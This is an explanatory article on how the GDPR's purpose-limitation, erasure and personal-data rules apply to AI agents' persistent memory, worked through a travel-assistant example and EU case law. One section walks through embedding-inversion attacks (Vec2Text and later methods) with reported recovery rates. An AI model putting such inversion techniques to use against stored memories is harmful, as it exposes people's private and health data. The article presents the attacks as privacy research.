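# Purpose limits and erasure rights for the persistent memory of AI agents

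## How an agent remembers a conversation, and which law applies

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a trip or sorting mail. Many of them keep a long-term memory of their users, so that a user does not have to explain the same allergy or work project in every session. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers that memory just as it covers a shop's customer file. Two of its requirements are awkward for software that remembers by default. An organisation may use personal data only for purposes compatible with those for which it collected the data, and on certain grounds it must erase the data when the person asks. California and China have comparable laws, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote none of the three with language-model agents in mind. How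 well these laws fit agents depends a good deal on how the memory works.

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that memory is an extra component. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum), distinguishes an agent's temporary context from a separate store that persists from task to task. The context holds instructions and recent exchanges while the agent works on a task, and the system deletes it when the task ends. Agent memory is the information in the persistent store, which the agent keeps outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and reuses in later sessions.

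### From message to memory

Suppose Maria asks an assistant to plan five days in Lisbon and adds that her sister Ana, who is coming along, has epilepsy. Requests like this are ordinary enough that a report on the website of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's national authorities, works through an AI travel and schedule assistant as one of its three sample risk assessments (the EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025)). What happens to Maria's sentence next follows a loop that Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe for mem0, an open-source memory layer, and for products like it:

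1. The message arrives and the software stores it as it came. A raw input of this kind, whether a message, an email or a file, is a source record.
2. The software converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and searches for stored memories with similar embeddings. The data structure that holds the embeddings and finds the nearest ones is the vector index.
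3. The software puts the new message, a short window of recent messages (ten in mem0) and the memories it found into a single prompt for a language model.
4. The model writes new memories. It may extract a fact ("Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy"), correct an older fact or summarise the session.
5. The software computes an embedding for each new memory and adds it to the vector index.
6. When Maria comes back, the search finds these memories and the model writes again with them in view.

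Facts, summaries, profile entries and embeddings are all derived memories, meaning that the agent wrote them from source records or from earlier memories. Memories derived from earlier memories cause most of the trouble. Suppose Maria returns a week later to plan a weekend in Porto. The software retrieves the summary of the Lisbon session and puts it in the model's prompt, and the model adds "prefers hotels near hospitals" to her profile. Maria never wrote that line. It comes from a summary based on her message, and someone who read only the profile could not trace it back to Ana.

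Derived memories accumulate quickly. In one run by Ameur and colleagues on LoCoMo, a collection of long test conversations, a model wrote 967 of them from 2,795 turns of dialogue, about one for every three turns. The researchers also planted 35 invented secrets in the conversations. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, copied 14 of the secrets exactly into derived memories and recorded the topic of 22.

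An agent can also keep using a memory that is no longer true. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts agents that reset after each task with agents that carry state forward. To check an agent that resets, a developer only has to look at the current prompt and actions. If the agent carries state forward, a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the query better. For example, if Ana's doctors withdrew the diagnosis and Maria mentioned the change in passing, the assistant might keep looking for hospitals. Much of the research in the survey deals with accumulating and retrieving such state, and less of it with governing or discarding what an agent has stored.

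### Where one sentence ends up

By the end of the second session, Maria's remark may have left traces in eight places.

| Place | What it holds in Maria's case | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Her message, word for word | Maria typed it |
| Fact store | "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy" | The model extracted it from the message |
| Session summary | "Planning Lisbon trip with sister, who has epilepsy" | The model condensed the session |
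| Profile | "Prefers hotels near hospitals" | The model inferred it from the summary |
| Vector index | An embedding of each stored text | The software computed it |
| Change history | Earlier wordings of the fact, including deleted ones | The memory software logs its own edits |
| Backup | Copies of everything above, as of the last backup | The storage system made them on schedule |
| Model weights | Possibly some trace of the message | Only if the provider trains on conversations |

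Not every product has all eight. The change history is the easiest to overlook. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 2.2.1 and found a second, unencrypted database with raw messages and the history of each memory. The delete function wrote the text of the deleted memory into this database, so a user who deleted the fact about Ana would have created another copy of it.

The AEPD adds operating logs to the list, which it calls a shadow memory. Developers keep these logs to investigate faults and attacks, not for the agent to use when it plans a trip. But if several services run on the same language model, the model's logs can collect prompts from all of them, including data about people unconnected to any of the services. The number of memories also grows when one agent delegates to others. Each agent may have its own memory, as the CIANum note describes, and some systems add a memory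 that several agents share. An assistant that passes the hotel search to a specialised booking agent may leave a second set of records about Ana with that agent.

### Who answers for the memory

The GDPR attaches rights and duties to a few defined roles. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, and calls that person the data subject. Identification can be indirect, so "Maria's sister" may identify Ana even if the assistant never stores her name. Maria is also a data subject of the same sentence, since it reveals her travel plans and something about her family. It is harder to say whether a profile line that never mentions Ana, or a list of numbers, also counts as data about her. The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the member states want to keep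 the existing definition of personal data, according to an October 2026 report by White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The main duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data is processed. Two organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, under a contract. The agent is none of these, however independently it operates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that both the GDPR and India's data protection act treat an agent as the controller's instrument, so whoever deploys the agent is responsible for what it does with personal data.

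If Maria uses a consumer assistant, the controller is almost certainly its provider. The AEPD's guide leaves out domestic use, so this conclusion rests on the definition of a controller. The provider decides whether the product has a memory at all, what the model extracts and how long the records stay. It may also use the records for its own purposes. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the practices of five providers and described one service that personalises advertising by default and, where memory is on, uses stored memories to select the ads. Maria did not set that purpose, so a company that uses her memories this way cannot plausibly call itself her processor.

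The answer changes if Maria's employer runs the agent. The AEPD gives a nearly identical example, in which an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and the weather, and buys the tickets. It suggests imagining a human office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same work and asking who would be responsible. The employer would be the controller. If it buys the agent as a service, the vendor is a processor, just as a hired travel agency would be. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider deploying an agent for a business client needs to document whether it is a controller, processor or joint controller, and that deciding this requires legal rather than technical analysis.

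The travel-agency comparison works less well when the vendor has its own uses for the data. The AEPD warns that outside services may use the data for purposes unrelated to the controller's, and gives retraining language models as its first example. Such reuse may be lawful, but a vendor that decides to reuse the data this way is a controller for that part of the processing.

Hosted memory services store and retrieve memories for other companies' agents. Under the AEPD's analysis, such a service is a processor when it saves the context of a user's interactions so that a client's agent can function. If the developer installs memory software on its own servers and runs the whole agent there, no outside company handles the data, so there is no second company to assign a role to.

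Several of these arrangements tend to occur at once. Maria's assistant may send her dates to a booking site through a plug-in, and the site will usually be a controller in its own right. Plug-ins are one of the examples in the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the ICO, the British data protection authority, on who controls what along the AI supply chain. According to the CIANum note, a person may be unable to tell from outside which agent collected a piece of information, where it went, or which controller to ask about it.

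### Maria's exemption and Ana's rights

Maria also chose to tell the assistant about Ana, and the definition of a controller includes individuals. In a study of Google Assistant, van Mil and a co-author (2022) argued that its users are likely to be joint controllers with Google and outside developers, at least for collecting other people's data through it.

The household exemption normally protects someone like Maria. The GDPR does not apply to a natural person's processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and planning a holiday with one's sister is clearly such an activity. The UK's version of the regulation has the same exemption, in *Article 2 Material scope*. *Data subjects as controllers*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), concludes that consumers who use a chatbot this way need not answer other people's requests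 about what they typed. The exemption does not cover activity connected to professional or commercial work, so a self-employed travel agent who entered the same sentence about a client would have a controller's duties. The EU's Court of Justice has also read the exemption narrowly.

The household exemption does not help the provider, because it covers only processing by a natural person and a company is not one. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, confirms that the regulation applies to controllers and processors that supply the means for other people's household activities. So even if a court accepted van Mil's argument and denied Maria the exemption, she would share the provider's duties, not take them over. The IAPP article suggests the provider might also escape these duties if one follows an opinion from Hamburg's data protection authority. But that opinion was about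 whether a trained model contains personal data, so it does not carry over to a memory store, which is a database with Ana's name in it.

Ana has never opened the product or accepted its terms, but she is still a data subject because the information relates to her. If the provider has an establishment in the EU and processes the data in the context of that establishment's activities, the GDPR applies wherever the servers are and wherever Ana lives. She may then ask whether the provider holds data about her, obtain a copy and learn where the data came from. Even if she doesn't ask, Article 14 requires an organisation that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the person within a month at the latest. There is an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider with no contact details for Ana would presumably rely on it, and she might then not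 know that the record exists.

### The rules that matter for memory

Six parts of the GDPR bear on what the provider may do with the record.

Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Maria mentioned the epilepsy so that the assistant could plan a trip. "The purpose" is hard to define when an agent can do almost anything.

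Data minimisation limits data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. For Lisbon, "needs a hospital within reach" might have been enough, without a diagnosis or name.

Storage limitation means that a controller may keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. By default, the agent's memory of the trip remains stored after the trip ends.

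Every use also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, and the available bases differ for the two sisters. The provider can argue that it needs Maria's data to perform its contract with her, but it cannot use this basis for Ana's data, because the data subject must be a party to the contract. Nor can Maria consent on her adult sister's behalf. That mainly leaves the provider's "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against Ana's. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the legal basis for persistent memory without a specified purpose among the open practical questions, and this question arises even when the memory holds only the user's own data.

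The right to erasure lets a person have a controller delete their personal data without undue delay on listed grounds. These include that the data are no longer necessary, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the processing was unlawful from the start. There are exceptions, for instance where the controller needs the data for a legal claim.

Finally, in addition to requiring a lawful basis, the law prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 applies. Ana's epilepsy is plainly health data, and it is hard to find an exception that fits. One exception covers data that people have made public themselves, but Ana has not made her condition public. The exception for vital interests applies only if she cannot consent, and the medical exceptions require health professionals or public health authorities to be involved.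 Her explicit consent would be enough, but the provider has no relationship with her through which to ask for it.

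## Whether summaries and embeddings are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. Maria's message is clearly personal data, and so is the extracted fact, which gives Ana's name and diagnosis. A provider could more easily argue that the rest is not, because the session summary omits Ana's name, the profile entry omits Ana altogether, and an embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that no human can read. If one of these were not personal data, the GDPR would not limit how long the provider could keep it or what the provider could use it for.

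### Content, purpose or effect

Information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable natural person. The main authority on "relates to" is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed with the institute.

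The Court agreed with Nowak that his exam script was his personal data. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The script's content reflected what Nowak knew and how he thought, the institute had collected his answers to evaluate him, and the result could affect his chance of entering the profession. The Court held that the examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. It added that the comments were the examiner's personal data too, since the same information can relate to several people.

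A derived memory is more like the examiner's comments than the script, because it records a language model's interpretation of a person's words. *Nowak* interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of personal data has barely changed, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on the same test. According to the EDPB, information about a relative can relate to a person by its purpose if someone is likely to use it to evaluate, treat or influence that person. Information relates to a person by its effect only if there is a concrete possibility that the person will be treated differently as a result. The EDPB's example is location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes but that also shows when each driver takes a break.

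According to the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently. The distinguishing details may be about someone else connected to the person, so "Maria's sister" can identify Ana. The test gives the following results for the assistant's provider when applied to Maria's derived memories.

| Derived memory | Does it relate to Maria? | Does it relate to Ana? | Is it health data? |
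|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy" | Yes, it describes her family | Yes, by content | Yes |
| Summary: "Planning Lisbon trip with sister, who has epilepsy" | Yes, it describes her plans | Yes, by content | Yes |
| Profile: "Prefers hotels near hospitals" | Yes, by content and purpose | Arguably, while the provider can connect it to the summary | Probably |
| Embedding of any of these | Same as the text | Same as the text | Same as the text |

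The profile entry is clearly Maria's personal data. It attributes a preference to her, and the assistant keeps it to decide what to offer her. She never stated the preference and may not have it when she travels alone, but an assessment can be about someone even if it is wrong.

It is harder to say whether the entry relates to Ana, because its content does not mention her. But the EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even if the link only appears after further processing, and a provider that also holds the summary can see where the preference came from. The entry may also affect Ana, because the assistant will use it to choose her hotel. If the message, the fact and the summary were all deleted, the argument that the entry relates to Ana would be much weaker, and it would probably relate only to Maria.

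Whether embeddings are personal data is a simple question for the provider, because its software stores each embedding with the original text or a record number that leads to it. The software needs that link to use the embedding. Whether anyone could reconstruct the text from the embeddings matters only for someone who holds them without the text, such as an outside vendor or a thief.

### When an inference is health data

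Article 9's extra prohibition on processing special categories of data, such as health data, can cover information that only implies a sensitive fact. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people in certain public posts to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. They named spouses and partners but did not mention sexual orientation, which a reader could usually deduce from the partner's name. The Court held that publishing data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation is processing of a special category.

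The same reasoning applies to health data, which the GDPR defines to include data that reveal information about a person's health status. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024, C-21/23), the Court applied the rule to online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies. An order is health data even though the customer may have bought the medicine for someone else, because a conclusion about the customer's health needs only to be probable.

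A common objection is that a rule this broad has no obvious stopping point. An assistant's memory is full of details from which someone could deduce something about health, such as a gym visit, a restaurant order or a request for a ground-floor room. The Court has not set a precise threshold. "Prefers hotels near hospitals" is ambiguous on its own, since a nurse or a seller of medical equipment might have the same preference. The balance tips towards applying the rule to this provider because the agent inferred the preference from a summary that mentions epilepsy, and the provider can look up that summary.

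A stranger who read only the profile would probably suspect that Maria herself was ill. They would be wrong, but Article 9 would still apply to the entry, because the Court said in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The EDPB notes that the Court also held in that case that a dataset containing both sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive if its parts cannot be processed separately. A provider can handle a memory store entry by entry, so one remark about epilepsy need not make everything in it health data. A single summary that mixes museum bookings with a diagnosis is harder to split.

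### The same data in different hands

Many assistant providers rent a vector index. Suppose the provider of Maria's assistant sends its embeddings to an outside vendor, with record IDs but no text. The vendor might argue that it holds only numbers, and *EDPS v SRB* (2025, C-413/23 P) gives that argument some support.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, wrote off the shares of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sold the bank to Banco Santander. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them,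 and the dispute went to court.

The Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has a means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. A method does not count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, for instance because the law forbids the method or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

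This did not help the SRB with the duty to inform. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the Court assessed it from the SRB's perspective at that time, and the SRB could identify every author. The provider of Maria's assistant likewise has to tell her who receives her data, even if the vendor could never work out who she is.

Most vendors would not benefit either. When a company processes data on a controller's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the controller's perspective. A hosted vector index that only stores and searches embeddings for the assistant's provider is therefore a processor of personal data and has a processor's duties, even if the embeddings look meaningless to its staff. The EDPB reasons that the concept of a processor would have failed in its purpose if controllers could avoid the law by outsourcing.

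The vendor's own perspective becomes relevant if it uses the embeddings for itself, for example to train a better search model. It could then argue that it has no realistic way of identifying Ana. The EDPB's draft closes off several easy versions of this argument:

- A lack of motive is a poor defence, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- A clause in a contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal prohibition, and can only supplement technical measures.
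- Expertise the vendor doesn't have still counts if it could easily hire someone who does.
- If the vendor is reasonably likely to pass the data to a company that may be able to identify people, the data become personal for the vendor too.

What remains is a technical question about how much text an outsider can get out of an embedding.

### Turning an embedding back into text

An embedding model only converts text to numbers, not numbers to text, and many different texts can have similar embeddings. But anyone who can run the model can test a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target embedding. Embedding inversion reconstructs the text by repeating this trial and error. The invented example below shows how the best-known method, Vec2Text, works, with the embedding of "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy" as the target.

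1. **Guess.** A language model trained on pairs of embeddings and texts receives the target embedding and writes a first attempt, such as "A woman's sister is ill".
2. **Embed.** The attacker runs this guess through the same embedding model that produced the target.
3. **Compare.** Subtracting one list of numbers from the other gives the difference in meaning between the guess and the original, in a form a model can learn to read.
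4. **Correct.** A second model, the corrector, receives the target, the guess and the difference, and writes an improved version: "Maria's sister has seizures".
5. **Repeat.** The improved version becomes the new guess. The software usually keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those closest to the target, until the distance stops shrinking.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced the method in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words) exactly from their embeddings, and recovered full names from embedded clinical notes. They recovered fewer than one in ten 128-token texts word for word, using a different embedding model.

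The 2023 attack also required a corrector trained for the particular embedding model. Two papers from 2025 relaxed this requirement. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov) describes an attack that needs no such training and recovers the main content of a text rather than its exact wording. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues) shows how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one, without any matching pairs of texts to learn from. An attacker could then use the translated embeddings to infer attributes of the underlying documents.

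In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used an existing Vec2Text corrector to reconstruct several kinds of longer text from embeddings that databases had marked as deleted but left on disk. Reconstructions of 500 Wikipedia extracts of up to 512 characters scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. Most of the wording was lost, but the reconstructions scored 0.858 on a separate measure of meaning, against 0.606 for unrelated pairs of texts. The attack recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places in 98 biographies of living people.

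The corrector behind these figures had learned from Wikipedia passages, so it was working on familiar material, and people with Wikipedia biographies are easier to guess than Ana. To check that the names came from the embeddings and not from similar records still in the database, Chakraborttii and colleagues tested the 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the database, and still recovered something identifying from nine. On 1,000 invented clinical records, the attack found 49.9% of surnames, but on 100 real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand it failed almost completely, with a ROUGE-L score below 0.010.

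The main experiments assumed that the attacker knew which embedding model the assistant uses, which may not be true in practice. Chakraborttii and colleagues also report scores of at least 0.19 across three structurally different substitute models, and conclude that the attack does not depend on knowing the assistant's model.

Agent memories are closer to the easy end of this range than to the intensive-care notes, because extracting facts turns a rambling conversation into short, plain sentences. "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy", for example, is far shorter than 32 tokens. An index of extracted facts is therefore likely to leak more per embedding than an index of the raw conversations.

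For the vendor with its own purposes, a recovered sentence would not by itself settle the matter, since many people called Maria have a sister called Ana. But a memory service normally groups embeddings by user so that one person's searches don't return another's memories. The EDPB discusses an advertising company that receives only pseudonyms and lists of visited pages, and concludes that the company still identifies people because it can tell them apart and show them different adverts. A vendor that can see which embeddings belong to user 4821 is in much the same position, and each further memory it inverts adds detail, such as a home town or an employer. The vendor could credibly claim to hold anonymous data only if the embeddings weren't grouped by user and it had neither the text nor a practical way of inverting them. Even then, the EDPB would expect it to allow for foreseeable improvements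 in technology.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission wanted the definition of personal data to depend on who holds the information. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have limited the GDPR to organisations actually able to re-identify the person, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* explains. Under a recital in the proposal, reproduced in member states' comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), passing information to someone who can identify the person would make it personal data only for that recipient. This is narrower than the EDPB's reading of the case law, under which it may be personal data for the sender too. The change would have most helped an embedding vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, but it would have done little for the assistant's provider, which knows whose memories it holds.

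The member states did not accept the new definition. The IAPP reported on a leaked draft of 20 February 2026 in which the Council's presidency had removed it. The EDPB and the EDPS had objected to the change in a joint opinion, and the head of the EDPS warned, according to White, that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." In the member states' March comments, Austria welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition, but Sweden wanted to keep discussing a new one.

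Part of the idea returned in a more limited form in a text of 3 September, which left the general definition alone but added that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that this position keeps the definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

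Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too, and in late October it had none. In its *Ranking*, the privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the package's GDPR and ePrivacy provisions. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 definition of personal data applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

### Whether summarising makes data anonymous

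The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, provide a way to test whether replacing a user's words with a shorter, vaguer summary counts as anonymisation. Once final, the guidelines will replace an opinion from 2014. The public consultation ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026), so details may still change.

The guidelines contain three criteria, which update the older tests of singling out, linkage and inference:

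- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same individual somewhere else.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an identifiable person. "Meaningful" excludes conclusions that one could equally draw from general knowledge, or that could not affect the person's rights and interests.

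Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate whether the failure lets someone distinguish an individual.

The EDPB also gives a formal version of the inference test, which suits summaries well. Let D be the original records, D′ the same records without anything about Ana, and A the process that writes the summary. If a reader can infer Ana's epilepsy from the summary A(D) but not from A(D′), the inference depends on her data and the summary relates to her. If the reader can infer it equally well from both, the inference comes from knowledge about people in general.

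A summary can remain personal data even without names and account numbers. Suppose the provider removes these from session summaries that it copies into a pool for product research. Maria's now reads: "User planned five days in Lisbon in May with sister, who has epilepsy." The combination of city, length, month, companion and diagnosis is probably unique in the pool, so it singles out one record. A hotel or airline could use its own guest list to link the dates and the pair of travellers to a booking. A colleague who knows that Maria and her sister Ana went to Lisbon in May would learn that Ana has epilepsy, but could not infer this from a pool rebuilt without Maria's session.

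The summary therefore fails all three criteria, but the EDPB would still let the provider consider who can realistically access the data. In one of its examples, a research institute has deleted the original patient records and protects the remaining table well, and nobody likely to obtain the table knows which patients are in it, so the possibility of linkage is not decisive. The travel assistant's provider cannot make this argument while it keeps Maria's message and account, because it can search its own logs for the Lisbon trip.

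A summary of many users' sessions can be anonymous. Suppose instead that the provider's software reads 4,000 sessions and writes one line into a memory that serves all users: "Visitors to Lisbon who want a hospital nearby usually choose hotels in the centre." The line contains no individual record to isolate and nothing to match with a guest list. Someone who knows about Ana's condition might guess from it where she stayed, but the other 3,999 sessions would have produced the same line without hers. It is anonymous for the same reason as the EDPB's example "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might guess that a man called Connor likes green.

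Comparing two aggregate figures can reveal information about one person if the groups they cover differ only by that person. The EDPB describes a company that publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report gives €480,000 for a team that contains five of them. Anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. A shared memory that the software rewrites every week carries a similar risk. If it mentions 12 travellers with epilepsy one week and 13 the next, someone who knows that Maria was the only new user can work out that the addition came from her session.

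Ordinary agent memory is much more like the failing case. The software writes summaries and profiles about one user so that the assistant can treat that user differently, and the EDPB lists data with such a use among the simple cases where the criteria are unnecessary. Condensing can also preserve revealing details, as it did with many of the secrets that Ameur and colleagues planted. Vague details offer little protection because a profile accumulates them, and fifty imprecise preferences can distinguish a user more reliably than one exact sentence. In another of the EDPB's examples, a street has many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog.

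Producing even the summary that counts as anonymous involves processing personal data. According to the EDPB, anonymisation therefore needs a lawful basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9 as well. The provider already had trouble finding such an exception for recording that Ana has epilepsy. It needs one again when its software reads the 4,000 sessions, including hers, to write a summary that isn't about any individual.

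## When a remembered fact may be used for a new purpose

The summaries, profile and embeddings that the provider holds about Maria are personal data, so purpose limitation governs what it may do with them. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to specify its purposes and to keep any later use compatible with them. A hotel booking site can do both fairly easily, because it knows in advance how it will use a guest's name and dates. The provider of a general assistant knows much less about how it will use what it stores. Today its software stores the fact that Ana has epilepsy, and next month Maria may ask about insurance, a cookery course or a job application.

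### A forgotten test database

The Court of Justice explained how the two requirements fit together in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had collected its customers' data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. After a server fault in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, and did not delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data about some 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the company 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaching both purpose limitation and storage limitation.

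Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original, because it kept subscribers' data accessible until the errors were gone. The authority said that testing was a separate purpose. The Court treated the copy as made for testing but held that purpose limitation did not rule it out. Errors in the subscriber database can disrupt the service that customers pay for, so the tests were specifically linked to the customers' contracts and did not go against what customers could legitimately expect. The Court saw no sign that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone, but it left the Budapest court to check.

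The Court considered separately whether Digi had kept the copy too long. Digi said the extra storage, which lasted more than a year, was an oversight, but the Court called that argument irrelevant. The Budapest court later annulled the authority's first decision, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, but the long storage still counted as a breach of storage limitation.

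Under the judgment, a controller has to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly, so the provider cannot store Maria's remark first and look for a use later. Any operation after collection is "further processing", even copying data from one database to another. This includes extracting the fact about Ana from Maria's message or computing an embedding. But compatibility becomes an issue only if the later operation has a different purpose. Condensing the message to plan the Lisbon trip serves the original purpose, but retrieving the summary for something else raises the issue.

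### What makes a new use compatible

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The list is not exhaustive and gives the factors no weights.

1. The link between the purposes. Digi's tests helped to keep the subscription service running. A provider that opens Maria's records to repair a faulty memory store could make the same argument, but a provider that uses them to sell advertising could not.
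2. The context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller. Recital 50 refers to what people can reasonably expect. Maria is a customer and can expect the assistant to recall what she told it. Ana has no relationship with the provider, and the most she probably expects is that her sister will use the information to look after her.
3. The nature of the data. Special categories count against reuse, so Ana's diagnosis needs a closer link than Maria's taste in museums.
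4. The possible consequences for the people the data are about. An agent can act on what it retrieves, so a remembered diagnosis may end up in an email or a web form as well as in a reply to Maria.
5. Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation. These are harder to apply in an agent, because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, it may take in new data in real time, before anyone can pseudonymise them.

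In its judgment, the Court told national judges to consider all the circumstances, and said that these factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the later use. That is hard to reconcile with a reading included in Bird & Bird's account of the Hungarian proceedings, under which meeting even one factor may be enough.

Under Recital 50, a use that passes the test needs no new lawful basis, provided the controller met all the requirements for the original processing. The provider of Maria's assistant had trouble finding an Article 9 exception for recording Ana's epilepsy. If it had none, it cannot fix that by showing that a later use resembles the first one.

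### When the person consents

A controller can skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate measure for certain public objectives. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a case of the second kind, about whether a party to a Swedish civil lawsuit had to produce an electronic staff register compiled for tax inspections. A court might likewise order an assistant's provider to produce someone's stored memories as evidence, if national law allowed it and the order was proportionate.

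Consent covers only the specific purposes for which the controller requested it. If Maria agreed that the assistant could remember her travel details, the provider has to ask again before using them for advertising, and she has to agree by a clear affirmative act. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial agents, names seven products with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Memory is on by default in all of them except Mistral's. A user who has never opened the settings page has not consented to memory by leaving it on, so these providers need another lawful basis for it.

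*FORGETMENOT* distinguishes facts that users explicitly ask an agent to remember from facts that the software stores automatically. If Maria had written "remember that Ana has epilepsy", the provider would have good evidence that she expected the assistant to use the fact again. But her request would not count as consent to a new use of Ana's diagnosis, because only Ana can give that consent.

### Whether "helping the user" is a purpose

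Whether a use counts as a new purpose depends largely on how the provider originally described its purposes. If it wrote "to plan the trip you ask about", using a remembered fact to answer an insurance question a month later is a new purpose. If it wrote "to personalise your experience" or "to help you with your tasks", that use arguably falls within the original purpose, in which case the compatibility test doesn't apply.

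The best argument for accepting such wording is that it describes what people want from an assistant. Someone who employs a human assistant does not list when the assistant may remember an allergy, and would be irritated to have to repeat it. A provider that tried to list every task would produce a notice that hardly anyone read, and the next unusual request would make it incomplete. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), the EDPB's predecessor, described purpose limitation as a way to reconcile predictability with a "pragmatic need for flexibility", and the Court referred to the same balance in *Digi*. A user who turns on a feature called memory can predict that old conversations will influence new answers. On this view, the law should focus on surprising uses, such as selling the data, and not treat every change of subject as a change of purpose.

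The best argument against a purpose as broad as helping Maria is that it makes most of the other rules ineffective. Almost everything a useful agent does for her counts as helping her, so a later use would almost never need the compatibility test. Data minimisation and storage limitation would not make up for this, because both depend on what is necessary for the purpose, and nearly any fact could help her one day. In 2013 the Working Party gave similar phrases, "improving user experience" and "marketing purposes", as examples of statements that are usually too vague on their own, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party clarifies purpose limitation principle*.

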